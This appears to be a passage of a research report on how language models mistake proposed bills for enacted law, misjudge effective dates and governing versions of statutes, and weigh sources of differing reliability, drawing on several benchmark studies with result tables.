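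Prior knowledge also affected how models answered the hypotheticals. When the altered sentence was based on a true fact, models were more likely to give that fact as the answer, even though the text no longer asserted it. When it was based on a falsehood, most models scored higher because they answered "None" more often. Basmov and colleagues think many of these correct answers came from the sentence contradicting what the model knew, not from the model understanding "might". Sometimes a model ignored the text altogether. One answered "Euro" when given a sentence saying that the Deutsche Mark "may be" Germany's currency now.

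A bill introduced after a model's training cutoff resembles the imaginary sentences because the model has no prior knowledge of it. A draft that repeats duties from an existing law is closer to the true ones. If the pattern holds for policy, a model would be more likely to report that draft as law, and an analyst would be less likely to notice the error because it looks plausible.

However, the experiment probably exaggerates the problem. The instructions asked for the shortest possible answer or "None", which left no room for a hedge such as "possibly women's rights". A person given the same instructions might also write "women's rights". A model writing a summary has space to keep the hedge, but the experiment didn't test whether it would. All five models are also long out of date.

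Evidence on somewhat newer models comes from a different task, keeping what someone believes apart from what is true. A team led by James Zou and Mirac Suzgun, whose work Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) describes, put 13,000 questions to 24 models. They included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*. Some questions asked whether a statement was true. Others stated a belief and asked the model to confirm that the person held it. The publisher's press release, in Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, gives these averages:

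| Measure | Models older than GPT-4o | GPT-4o and later models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in checking true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in checking false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Reduction when the belief is false, "I believe that..." | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Reduction when the belief is false, "Mary believes that..." | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The last two rows compare how well models acknowledged false beliefs and true ones. In the newer models, the difference was small for other people's beliefs, but for the user's own beliefs it was not much smaller than in older models. Zou told Stanford that models designed for step-by-step reasoning also had trouble.

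Zou gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT they believe that humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction the user believes people use. The correct answer is 10%, but ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth or asks for more context. Scimex's own introduction to the press release wrongly says that the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief". The problem was that they corrected the belief instead of answering the question.

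The correction was the wrong answer to that question because the user asked about a belief, not about the brain. But people rarely ask a chatbot what they themselves believe, and someone who states a falsehood in an ordinary conversation usually benefits from hearing that it is false. A model can also acknowledge the belief and correct it. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a lecturer at Toulouse Business School who was not involved in the study, told Science Media Centre Spain that a model should register the belief first and then check the fact if appropriate.

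Policy work often requires a model to identify what someone is assuming and correct it if it's wrong. Suppose a compliance officer writes in December 2026, "I believe the RAISE Act already applies to us. What does my plan assume about the act?" A good answer would be that the plan assumes the act is in force, but the act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The officer needs both pieces of information to find the part of the plan that depends on the mistake and fix it.

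Date confusion can also lead a model to correct a belief that is true, such as the belief that Illinois has enacted SB 315.

### Claims that are partly true

Few claims about policy reports are simply true or false. A claim may follow from a report without appearing in it, or get three facts right and a fourth wrong. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, built a test from published policy reports to measure how well AI systems handle such cases. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), they asked each system to place claims in one of six categories of truthfulness. The systems chose the right category for 48 to 54% of the claims.

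The researchers drafted the claims with AI but had to revise them heavily because the systems struggled to write complex ones. Tests that one model writes for another may therefore leave out subtle errors.

*The Mirage of Grounded AI*, Pascal's newsletter post about the RAND report, gives more detail. ChatGPT wrote the post, so anyone relying on the category names or figures in the next few paragraphs should check them against the report. The table lists the six categories with invented examples, each a claim about an imaginary report that contains this passage: "Two of the five states studied have passed audit laws. Officials expect the cost of audits to fall. Developers expect it to rise."

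| Category | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Explicitly true | Two of the states studied have passed audit laws. |
| True by inference | Three of the states studied have not passed audit laws. |
| Partly true | Two of the states studied have passed audit laws, and audits there now cost less. |
| Divergent positions | The cost of audits will fall. |
| Contradicted | None of the states studied has passed an audit law. |
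| Unsupported | Audits have made AI systems safer. |

The partly true claim turns a forecast into a result, which is the same kind of error as reporting a proposal as law.

By this account, the test used 240 claims about 14 RAND reports, and 16 experts validated the claims. Standard retrieval-augmented generation, which searches the documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, scored 48%. GraphRAG, which first links the people, organisations and ideas in the documents into a network, scored 54%. A long-context system, which puts long stretches of source text into the prompt, scored 53%. With 240 claims, each score has a margin of error of about six points, so the test gives little reason to prefer one system over another.

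When the researchers reduced the six categories to true and false, the scores rose to between 75 and 80%. A claim placed in the exact category also counts as correct under true and false, so the systems judged between 21 and 32% of the claims correctly as true or false but put them in the wrong category.

Part of this rise comes from having fewer options. Random guessing would score about 17% with six equally common categories and 50% with two. A standard correction measures how far a system gets from guessing towards a perfect score:

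(accuracy − guessing) / (1 − guessing)

Six categories, at 51%: (0.51 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) ≈ 0.41  
Two categories, at 77.5%: (0.775 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.55

The gap shrinks from about 26 points to 14. The calculation is rough because the categories may not have been equally common, but it suggests the intermediate categories were harder even after allowing for guessing.

In one of the systems' mistakes, GraphRAG marked as true a claim that several outcomes related to teacher stress had all shown a statistically significant increase. The source report didn't describe one of them, difficulty coping, as significant, and the expert marked the claim partly true. The claim that Illinois will require annual audits from January 2027, which is a year too early, could pass in the same way. A check that allows only "true" or "false" has no option for a sentence that is mostly right.

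Some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible. RAND relied on individual experts' ratings and didn't measure how often two experts would choose the same category, so nobody knows what score a careful human would get. The test was easy in other respects, since only 17 of the claims were rated highly difficult and most could be checked against a single document. RAND tested basic versions of the systems and recommends trying newer reasoning models, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models of December 2026 can do.

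### Do the errors begin in reading or in answering?

A model might report a proposal as law because its internal processing never separated the two, or because it separated them but left the difference out of its answer. Fixing the first problem would mean improving how the model reads, and fixing the second would mean improving how it uses what it has read.

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models internally make a related distinction between events by how plausible they are. They used four categories: chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with "yesterday" inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense.

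As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. The researchers took the list for the full stop at the end of each sentence. They then paired sentences from two categories, such as probable and impossible, subtracted one list from the other, and averaged the differences over many pairs:

v = average of (r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the lists for the two sentences in a pair, and v is a direction in the model's internal space from one category towards the other. To classify a new pair, the researchers measured how far each sentence lay along that direction. They compared this method with a simpler one, which picks the sentence to which the model assigns the higher probability as the more plausible event.

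In models with at least 2 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the method based on internal directions matched or beat the simpler one, based on sentence probability, for every pair of categories in the test. Results were weaker in smaller models. The two methods sometimes differed widely. For example, only 5% of people thought it possible to "clean a cloud". The estimate from the internal directions of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, was 9%, while the estimate from the sentence's probability was 57%. A sentence's probability depends on much besides whether the event could happen.

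These results are encouraging but don't show that models distinguish laws from proposals. "The governor signed the bill" and "The governor is considering the bill" both describe probable events, and the study had no category for planned or pending events. It also compared the internal directions with sentence probabilities, not with what the models said when asked, so a model that passed this test could still write an inaccurate summary.

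The older reading experiments give some further evidence that the errors come partly from how models answer, not only from how they read. When Basmov and colleagues told the models to rely only on the text, most scores rose. Most models' scores rose again when a second step asked whether the text contained evidence for the answer the model had just given. The text hadn't changed, so the models must have been able to get more from it than their first answers showed. With every prompt, modal verbs and conditionals still caused more errors than plain statements.

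Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 answers questions about a document more accurately when the prompt labels the status of events in it. They had GPT-4 draft yes-or-no questions about documents containing events that were not established facts. Three experts corrected wrong answers and removed unsuitable questions, which left 450. One document, about a bus bombing in the Philippines, mentioned "claims" that the bus company had refused to pay protection money to militants. The question was whether the bombing happened because of that refusal, and the expected answer was no, because the document reported only a claim. GPT-4 answered 83.3% of the questions correctly without labels, 94.4% with labels from a small model trained for the task, and 97.8% with labels from human annotators.

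So GPT-4 could use an event's status once someone had labeled it. This doesn't show whether GPT-4 had failed to identify the status or had identified it but failed to use it, because the labels would help in either case.

A more direct experiment would apply the method of Lepori and colleagues to pairs such as "The state requires audits" and "A bill would require audits". Researchers could find the direction in the model's internal numbers that separates enacted duties from proposed ones, then check it on documents whose status the model overstated in its summary. If the internal numbers still marked those documents as proposals, the error arose when the model wrote the summary.

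## How models decide which law is in force

An analyst might ask a model when a law takes effect, whether it was in force on a certain date, or which version of it governs a particular set of facts. A model that answers one of these questions well may answer another badly. For New York's RAISE Act, the model only has to recall 1 January 2027 to give the effective date, but it has to compare that date with today's to say whether the act is in force. If a safety incident begins in December 2026 and continues into January, the model also has to work out which events count under the law, which it can't do from the dates alone.

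Two sets of test questions from 2026 cover these tasks using Chinese law. Neither includes bills, so they bear only indirectly on overstated status.

### Recalling dates and checking status

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the history of Chinese statutes. The models had to answer from memory, giving the exact date a version took effect, saying whether a version was in force on a given date, or naming the version in force on a given date. For example, the correct version of the Arbitration Law for 2 March 1998 was the original text, because an amended version did not take effect until 27 August 2009.

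The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, first when they answered directly and then when they reasoned step by step.

| Model | Effective date | In force on a date? | Name of the version in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6 → 80.6 | 66.9 → 90.8 | 60.0 → 58.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 → 85.8 | 64.2 → 92.9 | 59.5 → 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.5 → 85.4 | 60.8 → 90.8 | 45.6 → 57.7 |
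| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.0 → 59.0 | 49.2 → 78.9 | 40.0 → 37.4 |

Reasoning helped most with the yes-or-no question about status, probably because it let the model write down the dates and compare them. If half the right answers were "yes", guessing would score 50%, and reasoning would have moved GPT-5.4 from about a third of the way between guessing and a perfect score to about four fifths of the way.

When reasoning, all four models were more accurate about a law's status than about exact dates. A rough date is often enough to answer a status question, since a model that gets a law's start date wrong by two months will still give the right status for most of the time the law is in force. But policy analysts tend to ask about a new law close to its start date, when a two-month error can make the answer wrong.

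Models still had difficulty naming the right version of a statute. On average, in 85% of errors the model named the right statute but gave the wrong version label. Models were instructed to omit the label only for the original text, so omitting it for an amended version identified the wrong text. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, about 60% of its labelling errors were omissions and 8% were made-up labels. With reasoning, omissions fell to 30% and made-up labels rose to 19%. An analyst who asks a model which text of the RAISE Act applies should therefore check the version label as well as the date.

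### Choosing the law that governs the facts

Courts generally apply the law that was in force when the relevant events happened, which may differ from the law in force when they rule. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Chinese court ruling in 2023 on a guarantee from 2016. A guarantee is a promise to pay someone else's debt if that person doesn't. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes on 1 January 2021.

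To choose the right law, a model must first find the event that matters legally. In a dispute over what a guarantor promised in 2016, that event is the promise, which came before China's Civil Code took effect in 2021. Under the Supreme People's Court's transition rules, the earlier law applies by default. The model must then check for exceptions. The Code can apply retroactively if it better protects the parties' rights, or if it has a rule on the point and the earlier law had none. If the parties signed a contract before 2021 and kept performing it afterwards, the Code applies to disputes about the later performance.

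A search for the law in force in 2023 would return the Code, which is the wrong answer unless one of those exceptions applies. The choice of law can decide who wins. For example, if a woman's father died before his brother, the Code would let her inherit from that uncle in her father's place, but the old Succession Law gave that right only to descendants of the uncle's own children.

Huang and colleagues built a test called TALD-Bench from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024. Courts had applied the Code in half of them and the earlier statutes in the other half. The researchers gave each model the facts and the plaintiff's claims, removed the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions should apply. The provisions cited by the court served as the answer key. To limit costs, they ran each model on random samples of 100 cases from each half, four times. They scored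 each case like this:

score = provisions named in the correct version / all provisions named by the court, the model or both

Suppose the court applied three provisions of an old statute. A model that cites all three in their Civil Code versions scores 0. A model that cites two of them in the old version, misses the third and adds an irrelevant one scores 2/4, or 0.5, even though it cited no wrong version of a provision the court applied. A model that cites both versions of the same law, as a cautious lawyer might, gets no credit for including both.

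The table gives each model's average score with reasoning switched on. The last column shows the effect of adding a reminder to consider the timing of events and whether the law applies retroactively.

| Model | New law governs | Old law governs | Old law governs, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
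| LegalOne-8B | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Every model scored above 0.70 where the new law governed and below 0.25 where the old law did. Since the score also depends on finding the right provisions, GPT-5.4's 0.24 doesn't mean that it chose the right version in 24% of cases. But the new-law cases also required finding the right provisions, so trouble finding them can't easily explain such a large gap. Depending on the model, between 69 and 94% of the errors, weighted by how many laws each case required, came from citing the Code where an earlier statute governed. The reverse error never exceeded 14%.

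Huang and colleagues also tested some newer models. On old-law cases, GPT-5.6 Sol's best score was 0.41 and Claude Opus 5.5's was 0.32. Every model in the study did worse on old law than on new law, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

### Why the models chose the newer law

The models seemed to have learned the law they failed to apply. When Huang and colleagues showed them a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from, the models answered 88 to 100% of the 50 questions correctly. They also scored above 80% on 16 questions about the transition rules.

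Those 16 questions were easier than a real case in two ways. They stated the relevant timing outright, for example that the events took place before the Code and that no exception applied, so the model didn't have to find the decisive event in a long account of the facts. The prompt also told the model to recall the transition rules, which the main test's instructions didn't mention. High scores show that the models knew the rules when prompted to think about them.

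General reasoning ability explained little of the variation in models' old-law scores. Huang and colleagues compared these scores with published results on tests of science, hard academic questions and programming. The Spearman correlations were between 0.15 and 0.19, on a scale where 1 means two rankings match exactly and about 0 means they are unrelated. Setting a model to reason for longer had mixed effects. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.24, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed below 0.03 at every setting. The version of Qwen3-30B that answers directly scored 0.29, and the version that reasons first scored 0.02.

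The short reminder helped much more, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.14 to 0.47 even though it didn't explain how to choose between old and new law. Adding a summary of the rules and their exceptions usually improved scores further, but by much less. With the reminder, the correlations with general reasoning rose to between 0.47 and 0.70, which suggests that stronger models can do the task better once they are reminded to. These figures are rough because they come from at most 13 model settings, several of them from the same model.

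The researchers looked for signs of this in four open models that they could run themselves. Wherever a model's written reasoning mentioned a law or its period of validity, they calculated the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ p × log p

Entropy is 0 when a model is certain of the next token and rises as the model spreads its probability over more options. In Qwen3-30B, the reminder and rule summary together raised average entropy from 0.32 to 0.46 and the old-law score from 0.02 to 0.45. Entropy and accuracy also rose in the other three models. This fits the idea that the models had been settling on the Code too quickly, though higher entropy doesn't prove that a model is considering the old statute.

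The biggest gap in this evidence is that Huang and colleagues tested the reminder only on old-law cases. It may have made the models check dates, or just favour old law. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had no reminder, improved from 0.03 to 0.36 on old-law cases when it reasoned more, but fell from 0.80 to 0.61 on new-law cases, so a gain on one kind of case can come with a loss on the other. Anyone adding such a reminder to a prompt would need to test it on both kinds to see whether it has this effect.

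*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on 312 questions about German statutes. Without a search tool, the models did very badly on questions about amendments made after their training cutoffs. Web search improved their results inconsistently and made them markedly favor newer provisions when the facts called for an older version.

### Does a preference for newer law extend to bills?

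A model that applies the Civil Code to a guarantee from 2016 overstates the Code's status at that time, since it took effect five years later. The Code was in force by the time of the judgments, though, and TALD-Bench does not test models on unenacted legislation.

How models treat a bill may depend on the cause of this preference. If they favour the newest text, they may also favour a bill over the law it would replace. If they favour the law in force today, perhaps because most people who ask about law want the current rules, they would ignore the bill. TALD-Bench can't distinguish between these explanations because the Code was both the newest law and the current one. Researchers could test them by giving a model the facts of a case, the statute in force and a pending bill to amend it, then asking which rule applies.

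A model that prefers current law could still misapply policy that has only just started. If asked whether an AI developer broke California's rules in November 2025, it might apply SB 53, which took effect two months later.

### When the legal text or the status record is wrong

Analysts often give a model the relevant documents instead of relying on its memory. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps and what happens when the documents are misleading. The study used 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union laws in which one law affects the other, for instance by repealing it, extending its validity or making it obsolete. An AI model wrote the questions from the official texts.

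Each model answered without documents, with the two correct documents, and with altered copies. The alterations changed a law's effective date, scope or relation to another law, or added distracting material. The altered copies gave the reader grounds for a wrong answer but never stated one outright. The instructions allowed the models to ignore material that looked misleading.

| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents |
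|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Guessing among four options would score 25%. Gemini scored well below that, at 14%, so the altered documents must have led it to particular wrong answers, including on questions it could have answered from memory.

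Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority, but there may be a simpler explanation. Llama 3.1 lost least from the altered documents but also gained least from the correct ones, so it may have relied less on documents of any kind. The two GPT-OSS models did equally badly, although one is six times the size of the other. It is also unclear what a good answer would be, since a lawyer given a skilfully doctored regulation and nothing to compare it with might make the same mistake. The models are old or small by December 2026 standards, and the published scores don't show how much of the damage came from the changed dates.

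Inaccurate status records can also mislead models. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had models review answers that cited internet technical standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. With an accurate record of replacements, the models caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed those old standards as still in force. With this altered record, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 1 of the 24 affected citations and GPT-5.5 caught 9. Each had caught 23 when given the old and new documents without a record.

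A bill tracker that hasn't recorded a governor's signature leaves a similar gap. But omitting the tracker is a poor fix for bills, because a bill's text often gives little sign of whether it became law.

### Direct evidence on bills reported as law

At least one public account describes this error. In May 2025 a social media user asked ChatGPT which of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's bills had become law. ChatGPT listed two as signed by President Trump that year. One would have capped credit card interest at 10%, and the other dealt with geothermal permit costs. Neither had received a House vote. The user asked again and got a correct answer, then asked a third time and got the false one. This is an anecdote about a model that is now a year and a half old, and it doesn't show how common the error is.

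Some developers evidently expect models to mistake proposals for current law. *AI-Voyager* (2026), a system for public discussion of AI bills, uses one model to review what another writes. Under its instructions, the reviewer must reject claims that "present the suggested change as current law", but must not call a proposal unsupported merely because it isn't law yet.

No published study appears to have measured how often models report pending bills as enacted. The nearest tests cover replaced laws, altered laws and hypothetical sentences. Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by asking models for the status, as of several dates, of bills whose history is on the official record. They could count answers that overstate a bill's progress separately from those that understate it. Shah and colleagues used a similar control, asking about the same citation before and after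 its replacement so that a model couldn't score well by objecting to everything old.

### Chatbot answers about tax and voting rules

Audits of consumer chatbots mostly measure one kind of mistake about current law, outdated answers that give a rule that has lapsed or changed. They less often measure premature answers, which overstate a rule's status by giving it as current before it has taken effect.

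Evidence on tax law is limited. *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* (Woock) describes a test by the personal finance company NerdWallet, in which three people each asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity seven questions during the 2026 filing season. The chatbots answered three questions from an official practice quiz almost perfectly. On the open-ended questions, some answers offered an electric vehicle credit that was no longer available for the buyer's new car, and some wrongly said that none of a filer's $10,000 in overtime pay was deductible. Both errors look like answers based on older tax law. NerdWallet didn't count errors by type, and none of its examples shows a chatbot treating a proposed or future law as already in force.

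*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026, with web search on, by asking each one 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states. Of the 900 answers in English, 6% were outdated, another 6% were wrong in some other way, and 16% were right but incomplete. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest share of outdated answers, at 20% of its answers in English.

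The outdated answers often concerned recent changes that were easy to miss. In Pennsylvania, every model said in English or Spanish that officials could reject a mail ballot just because the voter had left the date off the envelope or written it incorrectly, but a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. In Arizona, five of the six models said voters had five business days after the election to fix a signature problem, but a temporary law had changed that to five calendar days for 2026. The researchers chose states partly because their rules had changed or might soon change, so the national error rate is probably lower.

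Other audits report very different error rates. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in late 2025. It found none for either in early 2026, although many answers were still incomplete. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study that found at least one error in nearly 36% of election answers. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate in October 2026, with rates of one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part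 of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit behind the audit says it got similar results on the web version. These audits asked different questions of different products, so an analyst shouldn't treat any one result as the error rate for policy work.

None of them reports premature answers separately. In the ten-state audit, an answer that presented a future rule as current would most likely count as "verifiably inaccurate", a category that includes invented requirements. The closest published example comes from Utah, where mail voters must write four identifying digits on the ballot envelope. In 2026, officials could still count a ballot without the digits by checking the signature. Nine answers to more general questions about mail voting mentioned the digits, but five of them left out the signature check, which made the rule sound stricter than it was.

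De la Fuente and colleagues offer their full data to other researchers. Some of their questions were about expected changes to election rules, and their answer key included upcoming changes in the law. About 54 of the English answers were classed as inaccurate, so one person could reread them in a day and count how many gave a future rule as a current one.

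## How models weigh sources and claims that cannot be checked

Readers can usually check an official record to see whether a bill has become law. But many other policy claims are supported only by what an official or a reporter has said, so readers have to decide how much to trust the source.

### How much a source should change a reader's mind

Under Bayes' rule, the probability that a source's claim is true depends on three numbers: how likely the claim seemed beforehand, how likely the source would be to make it if it were true, and how likely if it were false.

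Suppose a newsletter reports that a committee has approved a bill, and the reader had put the chance of approval at 30%. The newsletter reports 90% of real approvals. When a committee has not approved a bill, the newsletter wrongly reports an approval 5% of the time. The chance that the committee approved this bill is now:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 89%

A careless newsletter might report 60% of real approvals and also report an approval 30% of the time when there was none. Its report should raise the reader's estimate that an approval is real only from 30% to 46%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of the two rates, which is 18 for the first newsletter and 2 for this one. A source that would say the same thing whether or not it was true has a ratio of 1, so its report should not change the estimate, even if the speaker is senior.

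The probability that a source's latest claim is true also depends on how likely the claim was beforehand, so it isn't the same as the source's reliability. If the reader had given the bill a 2% chance, the good newsletter's report would raise that only to 27%.

A second newsletter with the same record would raise the 89% to 99% if its reporters had checked the claim themselves. If they copied the first newsletter, the figure should stay at 89%.

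### An agreement that nobody wrote down

A claim that cannot be checked may well be true, but the reader has no good way to test it. By contrast, the claim "Illinois will require annual audits from January 2027" is false, and anyone can show that from the act.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "SI", short for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account did say that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's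 *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That is consistent with Bessent's claim but doesn't confirm a specific agreement on military decisions.

Even the content of the agreement is unclear. Later in the same interview, Bessent said the two sides agreed that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement, which is narrower than "any military decisions".

Earlier events make some agreement plausible. Nover reported in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), published the same week, described Xi as urging safeguards while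 Trump "resists curbs". Bessent also had a reason to describe the talks favorably, since he was presenting the agreement as a major achievement of Trump's trip.

To use invented numbers, an analyst might start with a 40% chance that Trump and Xi made a definite agreement. The analyst might then assume that Bessent would announce a real agreement 80% of the time, and would describe a vaguer exchange as an agreement 30% of the time. His statement then raises the chance to 64%. If the governments' written statements would omit a real agreement of this kind 40% of the time, and would mention no agreement 95% of the time when there was none, the lack of any mention lowers the chance to about 43%. Another analyst could defend quite different numbers, but neither "Trump and Xi agreed" nor "there was no agreement" is a fair report of evidence like this.

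AsiaOne's headline attributes the claim by ending with "Bessent says", while Udinmwen's (2026) headline, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, states the agreement as fact. A longer version of Udinmwen's headline adds that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

### Whether reliable sources move a model's answer more

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give more weight to reliable sources. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as a country's ratio of teachers to pupils in a certain year, and recorded its reply. Then they told it that a named news site had given a particular answer and asked, "What do you think now?" The site's supposed answer was the true figure multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sites were real, and their reliability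 scores combined several existing sets of ratings.

The main measure, source discernment, is the Spearman correlation between the site's reliability and the size of the change in the model's answer:

change = |first answer − second answer|

Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, the scores ran from 0.019 to 0.06, where 0 would mean that reliability made no difference.

Pooling questions with answers on very different scales could weaken this correlation. A second measure avoids the problem by comparing trials that share a question and a claimed answer but name different sites. The more reliable site produced the larger change 51 or 52% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely above the 50% expected by chance. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small.

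Newer and larger models were generally better at keeping a correct first answer when a site contradicted it. GPT-5 kept its answer 92% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 53%. But newer and larger models were no better at telling good sites from bad. This matters for policy because a model has no correct first answer to keep when a claim concerns events after its training cutoff, so it has to rely mostly on the source.

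Part of the problem is that models don't fully follow their own ratings of sources. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site before answering, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the reference scores. The prompt told the models to change their answers more for more reliable sites, but the changes had a correlation of only 0.46 with the models' own ratings.

Hearsay probably doesn't explain why the scores were so low and close to chance. "This site said the answer is 40" is hearsay from the user, and a careful reader might discount it whatever site the user names. To test this explanation, the researchers reworded the prompt for two small models, GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini. One version said that the model had searched the web and verified that the site gave this answer. The other presented the claim as a search result. Neither version raised source discernment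 significantly, though with 2,000 trials for each model and wording, the check could have missed a small improvement.

Models use evidence of a source's reliability when the prompt states it. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models a log of river forecasts by two fictional villagers, one of whom was right 18 times out of 20 and the other 10. If a new forecast has a 50% chance of being true before anyone considers who made it, taking those records at face value would raise that to 90% for the better forecaster and leave it at 50% for the other, a gap of 40 points. The models' gaps ranged from 15.5 to 41.1 points.

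Guan then had the villagers explain events whose causes nobody could check, such as a fever that might come from conditions in the goat pens. Five of the six models still gave the better forecaster's explanation 18 to 30 points more credence. For spiritual explanations, such as spirits of the burial ground, the gap almost disappeared. There is no right answer to how much a good forecasting record should count toward claims that can't be checked. An analyst judging Bessent's claim faces the same problem, because a minister who is always right about tariff dates may still describe a private conversation too favorably.

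### When sources contradict each other

Models show much clearer preferences between types of source. In Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, 13 open models read two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place or organisation, then chose between the two answers. Because everything was invented, the models couldn't fall back on memory. The researchers first measured the probability of each choice with no sources named, then attributed the tables to invented sources:

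preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

If a model's probability of choosing A rose from 50% to 65% when a government agency backed A and a social media user backed B, its preference for the agency was 15 percentage points.

Overall, the models preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. This doesn't contradict the previous study, because a model can tell what kind of source it has from a name like "Civil Registry", but has to know about a particular news site to tell whether it is a good one.

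It is sensible to prefer government sources for the status of a bill, but less so when a government is describing its own success. A model that ranks officials above reporters will tend to accept Bessent's account over an article pointing out that no document supports it.

Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government over a social media user. When the researchers showed the user's table twice and the government's once, every model favoured the user's answer, although the second copy added no evidence. When they instead named two users above a single table, the models mostly stayed with the government. Repeating the text therefore had more influence than naming a second person, which is the opposite of what Bayes' rule implies. An instruction that repetition "should not influence your choice" reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original preference.

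News searches create the same conditions. AsiaOne's article is a Reuters report, and other outlets also print Reuters reports. A search for the Shenzhen agreement could put several copies of Bessent's statement into a prompt, and a model may treat each copy as separate confirmation.

Schuster and colleagues also gave the models the option "Can't be answered". Nine of the 13 models gave it a probability of 20% or less, even when no sources were named and nothing favoured either table. These were open models answering immediately with a single letter or number, so a current model that can reason first and explain its answer might do better.

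### One poor source and nothing to compare it with

A model often has only one document on a new policy. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), a test of media literacy, covers this case. Its documents, written by GPT-4o, describe invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy tracts. In one pair, the encyclopedia-style document gives an institute's budget as $11 billion and a short story mentions $9.5 billion.

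The test has three tasks:

- answer a question when the only relevant document is untrustworthy, where the correct response is to decline
- answer a question when a good source and a bad one disagree
- write a summary from several sources without using the bad ones

The prompts warned the models to disregard untrustworthy sources, but every model failed the first task more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the untrustworthy figure in nearly every case. They did much better on the second task. When asked directly, all of them could say which sources were better. It seems models can recognise a bad source but often use it anyway when nothing better is available. Models that reason before answering did better on all three tasks, though none was consistently reliable.

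Ahdritz and Kleiman scored the first task by how often models declined to answer, which is a strict standard for policy work. A reply such as "a short story gives the budget as $9.5 billion" would probably have counted as a failure, though it is harmless to an analyst and may even be useful. The score therefore doesn't show how often the models presented the figure as fact.

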